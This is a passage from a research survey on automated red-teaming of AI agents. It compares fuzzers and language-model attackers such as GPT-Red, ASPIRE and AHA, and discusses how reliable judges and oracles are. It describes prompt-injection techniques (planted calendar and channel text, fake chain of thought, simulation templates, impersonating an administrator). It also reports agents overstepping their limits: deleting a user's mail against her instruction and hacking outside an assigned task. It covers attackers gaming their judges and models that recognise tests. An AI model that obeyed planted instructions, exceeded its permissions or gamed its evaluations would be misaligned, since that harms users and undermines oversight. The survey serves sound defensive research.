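A search that works backward from sinks can find only failures that end at a sink. OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email with an ordinary mail tool, and deleting mail is not on ChainFuzzer's list of sinks. ChainFuzzer would also miss the agent that combines a patient list with a medication database. Its list includes database queries, but ChainFuzzer looks for planted text that alters a query, and nothing alters either query here.

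A tool with a short list of sinks can miss many vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues compared AgentFuzz with LLMSmith, an earlier tool that analyses code to find routes to sinks. LLMSmith missed 25 of 35 known vulnerabilities, 16 of them because its list contained only three sinks.

Developers can add to the list once they think of another kind of harm. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a directed fuzzer for flaws that let an attacker exhaust an agent's resources. The fuzzer found 36 such flaws in 16 of 20 popular agents.

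A fuzzer can also take its definition of harm from the tool's own documentation, as *ToFu* does (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026). If a tool is documented as reading files only within a certain folder, ToFu tests whether it will read files elsewhere, even though reading a file is not on the usual lists of dangerous operations. ToFu found verified bugs in 343 of 3,405 tools.

But ToFu tests each tool separately. It can find a tool that doesn't work as described, but not harm caused by a combination of tools that do. ChainFuzzer searches sequences of tools, but with a narrower definition of harm. Combining the two methods would still not catch the deleted email, because the mail tool worked as described. The deletion was wrong only because Yue had told the agent to wait.

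VeriGrey can search for harm caused by permitted operations, since a goal may be as simple as sending an email. However, a person has to write each goal in advance, and a check for whether the agent achieved it. He et al. make a similar criticism of most automated searches, including ChainFuzzer, saying that they rely on predefined goals, entry points or tests of success.

Even with the right goal, a search can miss a necessary step that the goal's description leaves out. VeriGrey achieved nine of ten goals on Gemini CLI. The tenth, scheduling a task to repeatedly download and run a program, needed scheduling software that was not installed. Gemini CLI could have installed it, but none of the planted instructions led it to do so, because the goal's description did not mention installation.

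### What the fuzzers are known to miss

Wu and colleagues report how many of ChainFuzzer's chains were correct, but they do not measure what share of existing vulnerabilities it missed. VeriGrey's percentages reflect misses only among the goals on its list.

Wu and colleagues tested ChainFuzzer on 20 applications, 13 of which also appear in the AgentFuzz study. Liu and colleagues found 31 vulnerabilities in those 13. Running ChainFuzzer on the versions Liu and colleagues tested would show how many of the 31 it finds. This partial test would be easy to set up, but Wu and colleagues do not report one.

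Of the three, only AgentFuzz has an estimate of how many vulnerabilities it misses. Liu and colleagues report that it found 34 of 35 known vulnerabilities (97.14%). This figure was almost bound to be high, because the list of 35 consists almost entirely of AgentFuzz's own findings.

AgentFuzz examined 828 places where the agents' code calls a sink. In a more informative check, Liu and colleagues read the code at a random sample of 83 places where AgentFuzz had reported no vulnerability, and found one real vulnerability. If the rest are similar, AgentFuzz missed about ten vulnerabilities in all and found roughly three quarters of the vulnerabilities that exist. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from one to about fifty.

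The flaw the reviewers found needed two interactions. The agent stored harmful text from the first request, and the text reached the sink only during the second, so AgentFuzz could not have triggered it with a single prompt. Flaws of this kind are also hard to spot by reading code, so the reviewers may have overlooked others in the sample.

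## How do language-model attackers search, and how do they compare with people?

In a fuzzer such as VeriGrey, a language model rewrites the inputs while a fixed program decides which ones to keep. A language-model attacker can make that decision as well. It starts with a harmful goal and repeats four steps:

1. Propose an attack.
2. Run the target agent with the attack in place.
3. Read the trajectory to see how far the attack got.
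4. Revise the attack, or drop it and try another.

Suppose an attacker wants the patch-finding agent to run a stranger's script. In the first run, the agent downloads the attacker's page but never saves the script. The attacker sees from the trajectory where the attack stopped and rewrites the page to make the script look like part of the fix. In the second run, the agent saves the script and then asks the user for permission to run it. The attacker can now leave the earlier steps alone and work on the last one.

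*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps an attacker to read the agent's trajectory. The attacker had three attempts at each harmful test that an agent running GPT-5-mini had at first refused. It succeeded on 34.2% of these tests when it made each attempt from scratch, on 37.8% when it could see its earlier attempts and knew they had failed, and on 45.6% when it could also see what the agent had done.

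In SIRAJ, the model also reads its earlier tests for a given harm before writing a new one, and looks for a different route to that harm. This produced an average of 28.4 distinct tool-call sequences for each agent and type of risk, compared with 15.6 when the model wrote each test in one step without seeing the others, and 5.8 in a fixed benchmark. Most of the lead over the benchmark came from writing more tests. With equal numbers of tests, SIRAJ averaged 6.6 sequences and the benchmark 5.8.

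Information the attacker gains in this loop stays in its context window and is lost when the run ends, unless the search saves it. The search can do this by improving the attacker, building a map of the target, or recording an explanation of why an attack worked.

### Training a better attacker

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, stores what it learns in its weights. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders all improve by practising against each other.

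Each round starts with an ordinary agent task, such as making slides from downloaded reports. The training program picks a point where an outsider's content could enter and gives the attacker a goal, such as extracting private data. The attacker writes an attack and calls a tool that inserts it and runs the defender. The tool returns the defender's trajectory and feedback from judges. The attacker can repeat this before submitting a final attack. It earns a reward only if that final attack succeeds within the rules, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task.

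In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The reward encourages this, because an attacker that has found one reliable trick gains nothing by finding a second. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one test with nine defenders, they tried the attacks found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses.

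That test shows that the attacks vary across defenders, but a developer usually has one agent and wants to know all of its weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red also produces diverse attacks within a single scenario, but they base this on reading examples rather than measuring diversity.

Training improved results beyond what the loop achieved alone. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's production models. On ten data-theft tasks outside GPT-Red's training, the original GPT-5.5, using the same tools, made similar progress on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

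GPT-Red works under limits meant to match what a real attacker could do. It can change only a single tool response, such as one search result, or a limited set of files that the user has not marked as trusted instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the content it will change. It can query the defender a limited number of times and sometimes sees the full trajectory afterwards.

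These limits restrict which compound failures GPT-Red can find. It could find the failure in the patch example, because one hostile page is enough to start it and the agent supplies the other steps. It could not find a failure that needs both a planted email and a planted calendar entry, each harmless without the other. It might split an attack between two files, but not between a file and a web page. It would also miss failures like the deletion of Summer Yue's email, where nobody planted anything. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that take several turns of conversation.

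GPT-Red succeeded against a working system it had not trained on, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the machine's agent to cut an item's price to $0.50, order a product worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. A check on the sender's identity could have stopped this, so the failure was serious but not compound.

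OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. The improvement was especially large for "fake chain of thought" attacks, in which the planted text imitates the model's reasoning. When tests delivered these attacks in a chat message, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

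The figure of under 4% was measured with the same attacker that helped train the defender, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise that attacker's usual methods rather than become robust in general. Wallace and colleagues partly address this by leaving some attacks and whole areas of work out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out test, and 89% in the best case. Its robustness did generalise, but far more attacks succeeded than the 4% figure would suggest. The held-out attacks were chosen to be hard, so these results do not measure the failure rate in ordinary use either.

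### Mapping the target

ASPIRE, the system that succeeded where VeriGrey had almost entirely failed, keeps a map of the agent it is testing. Before running anything, it reads the agent's tool descriptions. It lists the places where outside content can enter, the tools that read from them, and the tools that can change something or disclose private data, then connects these into possible paths.

He and colleagues represent each planned test as a skeleton

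*z* = (*C*, *M*, *E*),

where *C* is the harmful consequence, *M* the method of injection and *E* the environment that holds the planted text. For example, *C* could be an unauthorised email, *M* an instruction disguised as a task to follow up, and *E* a calendar event. A language model turns the skeleton into a test by writing the text to plant and an innocent user request, such as a request to review the day's schedule. ASPIRE can thus decide what kind of failure to look for before it spends any effort on wording.

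After each test, it updates the map. In an example from He and colleagues, planted calendar text reached the agent in all four tests and led it to send an email in two. The map would mark these links as supported, a route stopped by a confirmation step as blocked, and a route into the agent's long-term memory as untested. Other labels mark links that work only under certain conditions and routes the search has already explored heavily.

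Two language models with different instructions choose the next tests. The Explore expert looks for new consequences and little-tested places. The Exploit expert completes attacks that nearly worked and tries variations on those that did. He and colleagues ran the search with each expert alone and with both:

| Experts used | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
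| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A developer who compared only the success rates would choose Exploit over Explore and find less than a third as many vulnerabilities as Explore finds. A search can raise its success rate by repeating what already works. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Exploit, because without Explore it could use only the candidates from the initial reading of the tools.

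The totals also depend on what counts as unique. ASPIRE counts each distinct combination of consequence, method and environment, so the same weakness can appear several times if it leads to different harms. The 96 combinations use only six injection methods, so they vary much more in where an attack enters and what it does than in how it manipulates the model.

A person might easily overlook some of the entry points. In a simulated Slack workspace, ASPIRE put its text in the title of a channel with no messages. The agent read the title, took email addresses from it and invited outsiders to the workspace.

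When He and colleagues removed ASPIRE's map, no test succeeded. They conclude that a language model cannot find multi-step attacks without one. That seems too strong as a general claim, since GPT-Red has no such map and still broke many models, although not the ones in this experiment. The result does show that the rest of ASPIRE relies heavily on the map.

The map can also misdirect the search. If a path works in 10% of runs, the chance that four tests all fail is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so ASPIRE could easily treat the path as blocked. He et al. do not consider a failed test proof of security. But the Explore expert is instructed to switch to another entry point after repeated refusals, so a path that works only occasionally may receive few further tests.

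ASPIRE has more trouble when an attack must first get the agent through several preparatory steps. In AgentDojo's relatively direct tasks, it found attacks that reached 25 of the 27 tools that can change something. In AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer workflows, it reached 27 of 63. He and colleagues attribute the difference to tools that work only after the agent has met a series of conditions, which is where one would expect compound failures. ASPIRE can follow a long chain of consequences from one injection, but each skeleton has only one environment for planted text, so it does not represent an attack that needs two injections in different places.

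### Keeping explanations

A stored attack can stop working because the developer has fixed the weakness or because the attack doesn't suit the new task. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) try to tell these cases apart with a system, AHA, that records why an attack should work, the condition that makes it possible, and an observation that would prove the explanation wrong. One of its explanations is that an agent accepts a claim of ownership in place of real authorisation. Seeing the agent check who owns the resource would refute this explanation.

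AHA writes down the hypothesis and the refuting observation before it writes the attack, so that it cannot invent an explanation to fit the result. It then runs the attack, and a language model reads the trajectory and labels the hypothesis confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. AHA keeps an explanation after at least three confirmations, provided that at least one of the confirming runs caused the intended harm and

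(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6.

Three confirmations and one refutation give 4/6, or about 0.67, which is enough. Three confirmations and two refutations give 4/7, or about 0.57, so AHA would need more evidence.

Mao and colleagues ran AHA on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with three models and three benchmarks. AHA kept 117 explanations, 23 of them in a family called "harm split across steps." In their example, a user asks a coding agent for six routine configuration edits that together remove a project's security scan. The attacker here is the user and can send several messages, which makes this kind of compound failure easier to reach than with GPT-Red's single edit. The count of 23 covers only the explanations AHA kept, so it does not measure how common such failures are.

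Mao and colleagues tested whether the explanations were useful by freezing them and having a model write one attack for each new task, without feedback or retries. These attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest of five other search methods. AHA also used fewer test runs in its search than any of the other methods.

That lead is less conclusive because AHA used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 to develop its attacks, while the other methods used Qwen 3.7 Max. In a smaller comparison where AHA also used Qwen, it tied with the best other method on one benchmark, led by about one point on another, and led clearly only on AgentDyn, with 33.9% against 23.2%. This comparison left out AutoRISE, the strongest of the other methods overall.

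The five search methods compared with AHA were also weak baselines. Mao and colleagues replayed the attacks that the benchmarks' creators had published for the same tasks. Averaged in the same way, those attacks succeeded 37.0% of the time, more often than any of the five methods. AHA still did better, but by ten percentage points instead of fourteen.

Success during the search was a poor guide to success on new tasks. After every ten tests, a separate language model called the Critic reviews AHA's explanations for problems such as gaps in coverage and attacks that merely exploit the scoring. In one setting, removing the Critic lowered the success rate during the search only slightly, from 74.00% to 72.46%, but lowered success on new tasks by 17.78 points.

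The size of that drop is atypical. Across all the benchmarks and agents, removing the Critic lowered success on new tasks by an average of 5.8 points, and for one combination of benchmark and agent, removing it made no difference. Removing the requirement to state a refuting observation lowered success more, by an average of 13.4 points.

On one benchmark, Mao and colleagues used explanations found with one model to attack another. On average, these attacks succeeded 88% as often as attacks based on explanations found with the target model itself. The explanations also helped identify what to repair, and a set of fixes aimed at the enabling conditions lowered attack success on the same benchmark by 41.1 points.

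AHA also records links between explanations, such as when one weakness creates the condition that another needs. This is close to the structure of a compound failure, so combining linked explanations should in principle produce stronger attacks. Attacks that combined a linked pair did better than AHA's usual single-explanation attacks on two benchmarks, by 4.44 and 6.12 points, but worse on the third, AgentDyn, by 7.14 points.

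These differences amount to 8 more successes in 180 tasks, 12 more in 196, and 4 fewer in 56. With one attack per task, chance could explain some of this. On the two benchmarks where combining helped, it also did better than placing two separate attacks side by side, so the recorded link seems to have helped. The experiment does not show that a search can reliably build compound failures from weaknesses it has already found.

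### People and machines

The largest direct comparison of manual and automated attacks favours automation, but it mostly measures persistence. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 security puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. In a typical puzzle, the player tries to get a chatbot to reveal a secret. Counting each pairing of player and puzzle once, players who used automation solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

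Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a session of 8 attempts would have an 8% chance of at least one success, and a session of 472 attempts would have a 99% chance. Automated sessions could therefore succeed far more often than manual ones even if their individual attempts were no better.

The classification adds to the problem because Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the logs who had used automation. They started by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and sessions with 10 or fewer as manual, so a person who gave up after three attempts counts as a manual failure. Players who wrote a program may also have been more skilled or determined than the rest.

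When people working by hand did succeed, they were about 5.2 times faster than those using automation. This may reflect which puzzles they solved by hand, since people have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and machines carry it out. Their data do not clearly support this advice, because players who mixed the two approaches solved 63.1% of their puzzles, while those who used only automation solved 76.9%. However, players may have combined methods on the puzzles they found hardest. Much of the automation also consisted of ordinary scripts, so the study provides little evidence about trained attackers like GPT-Red.

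A competition held in late 2025 gives a closer comparison. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against agents running 13 models. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, each with a harmful action and a fixed place for the planted text. In most, the agent also had to hide the attack from the user in its final answer.

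The participants succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, they broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the organisers' main results.

Results like these depend heavily on who takes part. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. One person wrote every attack in the largest group, and these attacks told the agent that it was inside a simulation. That template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each wrote all the attacks in one of the other groups. If the person who wrote the simulation attacks had not entered, the competition might have missed them, much as GPT-Red missed many attacks when it trained against a single defender.

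Wallace and colleagues later had language models write attacks for the competition's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did much better still.

The size of any such gap depends on which human attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. They succeeded in 3.2% of all their attempts but 12.8% of their submissions. GPT-Red also tests drafts before submitting one, so 12.8% is the fairer figure to compare with its final attacks.

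People and GPT-Red also arrived at some of the same ideas. During its training, GPT-Red discovered the fake chain of thought, which was the participants' most successful strategy. A trained attacker can evidently find some of what people find, but we can't use this overlap to infer which attacks both missed.

Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it does not consider. The competition could not test this because its organisers chose the task, the harmful action and the one place where an attacker could plant text, and allowed the agent a single turn. GPT-Red is the stronger attacker within those limits, but finding many compound failures would require thinking of a second place to plant text, or of a harm that needs no attacker.

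## How does a search know that it has found a real failure?

A search can find only the failures that its oracle detects. If an agent does serious harm in a test and the oracle labels the run safe, the search misses the failure.

In software testing, the oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding whether a program behaved correctly. For ordinary software, a tester can often write down the correct output in advance. But Huo and colleagues point out that an agent may have many acceptable ways to answer the same request, and that what is acceptable can depend on who is asking.

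An oracle can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm by labeling a harmless run a failure, and somebody then has to review that run. It can also miss a failure by labeling a harmful run safe. Nobody reviews that run, so the error doesn't show up in the results. A developer who improves an oracle by reviewing only the runs it flags will therefore reduce false alarms without learning about the failures it misses.

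### Programs that check the final state

The simplest oracle is a program that inspects the environment after the run. In the patch example, a test script could try to create a particular file, and the program would check whether the file exists. ChainFuzzer's checks at each sink also give direct evidence that something happened.

However, someone has to write the check in advance, and it may detect a failure only when it happens the way they expected. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested the checks supplied with a collection of simulated attacks on agents. A check of one location found nothing when the agent saved the same stolen file under another name. In four tests that did not specify a target, the supplied checks caught one harm, while a language model that could inspect the environment caught all four.

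A check can also come too early. In one of these tests, a keylogger had not yet taken effect when the language model checked. A compound failure can easily be delayed in the same way, since an agent may save a script today and run it next week. Harm outside the test environment, such as what a stranger does with a leaked address, may leave nothing to inspect.

The checking program can also have bugs. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced one in a widely used agent benchmark. Its scoring function sets the database to the correct solution and does not restore it afterwards. Chen's harness scored each run after the session ended, so it read the correct solution instead of the agent's work. Fixing this lowered the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%. The benchmark measures whether agents complete tasks, but a safety check with the same bug would pass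 almost any harmful run.

### Rules over the trajectory

A rule can instead check the record of what the agent did. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys office supplies. It may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and up to $250 per day. Three $90 purchases are each within the first limit, but they total $270, which exceeds the second. A rule can easily catch this by adding up the day's purchases, but not by checking each one separately.

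Their insurance example is harder to check. Under company policy, any application with three or more significant problems goes to a more senior person. The first step finds four. Later steps reconcile two versions of an address, match a loss to a claim already on file, and dismiss a small discrepancy in floor area. Each decision is defensible, but the last step counts only one problem and does not refer the case. A rule that reads this final count would also approve the run. To catch the failure, the rule would have to recount the problems from the original documents.

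Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested what a set of rules can miss by inserting single faults into correct runs at a simulated customer-support desk. The eight rules caught every fault of four kinds and none of the other two kinds. In one of the missed kinds, the agent looked up the order twice instead of reading the refund policy. An extra rule that required a fixed sequence of steps caught all 50 of these faults, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the original rules had passed. Some of those flags are probably false alarms, since an agent can do the job properly in a different sequence.

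Some violations are visible only when trajectories are compared. Suppose a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. It offers Tuesday if Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting and Wednesday if it is a confidential interview, although the same days are free in both cases. Each offer is acceptable on its own, but the difference between them shows that the private reason for Monday's appointment influenced the answer.

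*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor cannot detect any of these violations if it reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. An assistant that ignored the secret could have produced either run on its own, so flagging one would sometimes be a mistake. Nine language models almost always approved the actions one by one, but flagged the violation when they could read both runs. A tester has an advantage over a live monitor because the tester can repeat a request with one hidden fact changed. The tester would need many runs of each version, since the model's choices vary even when the request stays the same.

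### Language models as judges

A language model can recognise harms that nobody wrote a rule for, but its errors are harder to predict. Mohammadi gave one language-model judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the correct versions of those runs equally often, so it couldn't tell them apart. When the same model received the whole trajectory and an instruction to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. Every faulty run contained only one wrong step, so the result doesn't show that the judge would recognise a compound failure.

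The whole trajectory is not always enough either. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge with the full transcript missed 12 of 27 safety violations that a grader with fixed checks had caught. It missed the same 12 when it also had the server's logs.

Setia and colleagues compared a judge that read the trajectory with one that inspected the environment without seeing the trajectory. Both judges caught 66 of the 127 harms, the environment judge alone caught 33, the trajectory judge alone caught 10, and neither caught 18. In most of the 10, the agent followed a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged.

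Counting a run as a failure when either judge flags it would catch 109 of the 127 harms, or 86%. It would also raise false alarms on 86 harmless runs from 6, with the trajectory judge alone, to 15. A single judge given both kinds of evidence caught slightly fewer harms than the two separate judges. With an account of events already available, it made about half as many tool calls to inspect the environment.

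Setia and colleagues needed human labels or an independent check for every run to count the 18 harms that both judges missed. A developer searching for unknown failures doesn't have those labels or checks.

### When three steps make one harm

Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity on single steps, meaning that it flags nine out of ten runs that contain one harmful step. To recognise the failure in the patch example, it has to notice that the script came from a stranger, that the agent saved that same script, and that the agent then ran it. If it notices each of these with probability 0.9, and the three are independent, it recognises the whole failure with probability

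0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

The judge now misses 27% of failures instead of 10%.

As with the success rates along an attack path, the result depends heavily on whether the judge's misses are independent. If the judge always misses all three steps in the same runs, its sensitivity stays at 90%. If it never misses more than one in the same run, its sensitivity falls to 70%. The real sensitivity could be even lower, because the 90% was measured on steps that were harmful by themselves, while each of these three looks harmless.

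Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs contain this failure and that the judge also flags 5% of harmless runs. It will flag about 7 of the 10 failures and 50 harmless runs. A reviewer can read all 57 and discard the false alarms. The other three failures are among the 943 unflagged runs, which nobody reads.

Reading some of the unflagged runs can catch failures that the search missed. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) had people reread trajectories for harms that its automatic evaluator had missed. Rare failures are hard to find this way. A random sample of 100 from the 943 runs would have only about a 29% chance of including any of the three.

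### How 312 candidates became 19

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, checked every failure that their automated search, LEST, reported. LEST started with 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A program altered them, for example by replacing a word with a near-synonym or one ethnic group with another. After automatic checks on grammar and meaning, 1,836 altered prompts remained, and LEST sent each one to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

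Three classifiers labelled each response as a refusal or as compliance, and the majority label counted. LEST reported a candidate failure when a model refused the original request but complied with an altered version. It found 312 candidate failures.

Three researchers then reviewed each candidate. The altered prompt no longer asked for anything harmful in 159 cases and still did in 88. In the other 65, the answer was unclear or the reviewers could not agree. The reviewers then read the responses to the harmful and unclear prompts, and judged that 94 did not really comply. Only 19 candidates, or 6.1%, had both a harmful request and a response that really complied.

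In a broader sample of 150 prompts that the program altered, 89.3% kept their harmful intent, compared with 28.2% of the prompts behind the candidates. This is probably because a model will readily answer a prompt that has become harmless, so the prompts that had lost their harmful intent were the most likely to look like failures.

Repeating the tests would not have solved this, because a model can give a helpful answer to a harmless question every time. Moshood and colleagues ran each candidate four more times, and about 80% of the responses again counted as compliance.

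The 19 still mattered because they contradicted six of the nine published safety claims that LEST could test this way. The count is also a minimum, since nobody reviewed the responses the classifiers had labelled as refusals.

The 6.1% comes from two chat models answering single prompts, so we can't use it to estimate how many reported failures of agents are real. An agent's oracle can often check for an action, such as a network request, which leaves less room for interpretation. But false alarms can still outnumber real failures in tests of agents. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether agents would sabotage AI safety research. A language model flagged some runs as sabotage, and every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm.

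### Attackers that learn to please the judge

When a judge's verdict is also the attacker's reward, training can teach the attacker to exploit the judge's occasional mistakes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) demonstrates this with models trained to solve maths problems, with a judge as their only source of reward. In one experiment, the judge accepted any answer that was not in the required box. One model was exploiting this flaw by training step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another wrote only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. A flaw in the judge therefore seems to matter most when the model is likely to find it by chance.

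Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, found that an attacker they were training at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had received undeserved rewards. They picked out 274 attacks that the judge had counted as successes even though its written reasons suggested that something else had gone wrong. One of the researchers reviewed these attacks and found that none had achieved its goal. The result doesn't give the judge's overall error rate, because the team deliberately chose suspicious cases. They also caution that a judge's mistake does not prove that the attacker learned to exploit it.

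An attacker can also win by breaking the test's rules. In one of the bank's tasks, the attacker must disguise a given piece of personal data so that a detector misses it. Leaving the data out also gets past the detector but reveals no weakness, so the training program gives the reward only if the data is present. GPT-Red's training similarly rewards only attacks that stay within its rules.

### Tests that don't resemble real use

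Even a correct verdict applies only to the test environment. Many automated audits use Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which one language model plays the user and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. Souly and colleagues found that this model sometimes invents suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. Made-up results can also hide a compound failure. If an agent installs a package that contains a hostile script, a model playing the installer may report success without the script ever running.

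The target may also recognise the test. In Souly and colleagues' audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

These figures are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave four newer models pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose it in 14% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2% and GPT-5.5 in 1%.

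Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of chat models, telling a model it was being evaluated greatly reduced a bias that the study was measuring. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an agent running GLM 5.2 concluded that its task was an artificial capability test, which led it to try hacks outside its assignment.

The effect measured in audits of agents has been smaller. In an experiment that Anthropic published, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code raised the share of audits that looked more realistic than real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often models cheated on their tasks.

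Ahlqvist and colleagues also made their audits more realistic by having a copy of the target criticise each of the auditor's moves. Concerning behaviour then increased in three of the models and decreased in GPT-5.5. Recognition of the audits as tests may not explain these changes, because the harmful requests had also become less blunt and more gradual. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the harm was stated openly, but it went along more often when the harm built up gradually or was part of routine work.

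## Why does search guided by known attacks tend to miss new ones?

An oracle can judge only the runs that a search produces, and many searches mostly produce variations on known attacks. This happens because some tests replay a fixed set of past attacks, some attackers learned their methods from past attacks, and most training rewards an attacker for succeeding, which favours whatever already works.

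### Replaying past attacks

Fixed test sets take few resources to run and make results easy to compare, but they don't change failed attacks the way a real attacker would.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters for 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to break its own safety rules. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, which revise an attack in response to what the defence does. For each defence, they chose the methods that seemed most promising from gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human effort. The attackers succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the defences.

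One of the defences marks trusted text, and another repeats the user's request. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time, but an evolutionary search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. These attackers had a lot of computing power, so the figures measure what a determined attacker can achieve, not how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

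The successful attacks weren't especially original. One presented the harmful task as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task, a technique Nasr and colleagues call common. A fixed test set can therefore miss a known technique when it is reworded, as well as miss new techniques.

Researchers now largely accept that defences need adaptive tests, and Damianakis and Psounis (2026) describe this as the agreed view in *AUTOPI*. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which makes those tests less useful for finding remaining weaknesses. *Heads of Security* (2026) proposes a defence against prompt injection and compares attackers trained against it and against an older defence. The attacker trained against the older defence wrote long texts that repeated the request, while the one trained against the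 new defence wrote shorter texts claiming that it already had permission. The shorter attacks failed in the examples shown, but the contrast illustrates why a test set suited to one defence may not suit another.

Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, found that most benchmarks for prompt injection in agents still replay the same attack text from run to run. They were introducing their own benchmark, so they had a reason to emphasize this fault.

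An adaptive attacker can still try the wrong techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which an attacker free to choose its techniques broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to one technique, in which planted text imitates the structure of a conversation, the attacker broke the model in 64% of the same scenarios. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but it evidently spent too many attempts on others.

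### Starting from past attacks

Designers of an adaptive attacker usually give it examples of attacks that have worked before. The security company Gray Swan trained an attacker called Shade partly on techniques from its public competitions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses Shade to test a new model, but warns that comparisons between models need caution because Shade had trained against Claude models. A model might do well against Shade simply because its weaknesses differ from Claude's.

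*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* describes an attacker prepared for training with the main ideas that GPT-4o extracted from a large collection of jailbreak papers. After its first round of training, the attacker succeeded 73% of the time against one defended model.

Guiding a search with known attacks is a sensible way to find weaknesses quickly. Even a language model that isn't given these attacks has probably read about many during its original training. Pi and colleagues saw a sign of this when their models drew attack graphs about equally well with and without a database of past attacks.

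But before training, the attacker will rarely propose a method that nobody has written about. Whether this matters depends on how far training can raise the chance that it proposes one.

### How rewarding success narrows a search

Suppose an attacker chooses among several strategies. Let *r*(*x*) be the probability that strategy *x* succeeds, *π*₀(*x*) the probability that the attacker chose it before training, and *π*(*x*) the probability that it chooses it afterwards. A common training method tries to maximise

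Σ *π*(*x*) *r*(*x*) − *β* Σ *π*(*x*) log[*π*(*x*) / *π*₀(*x*)].

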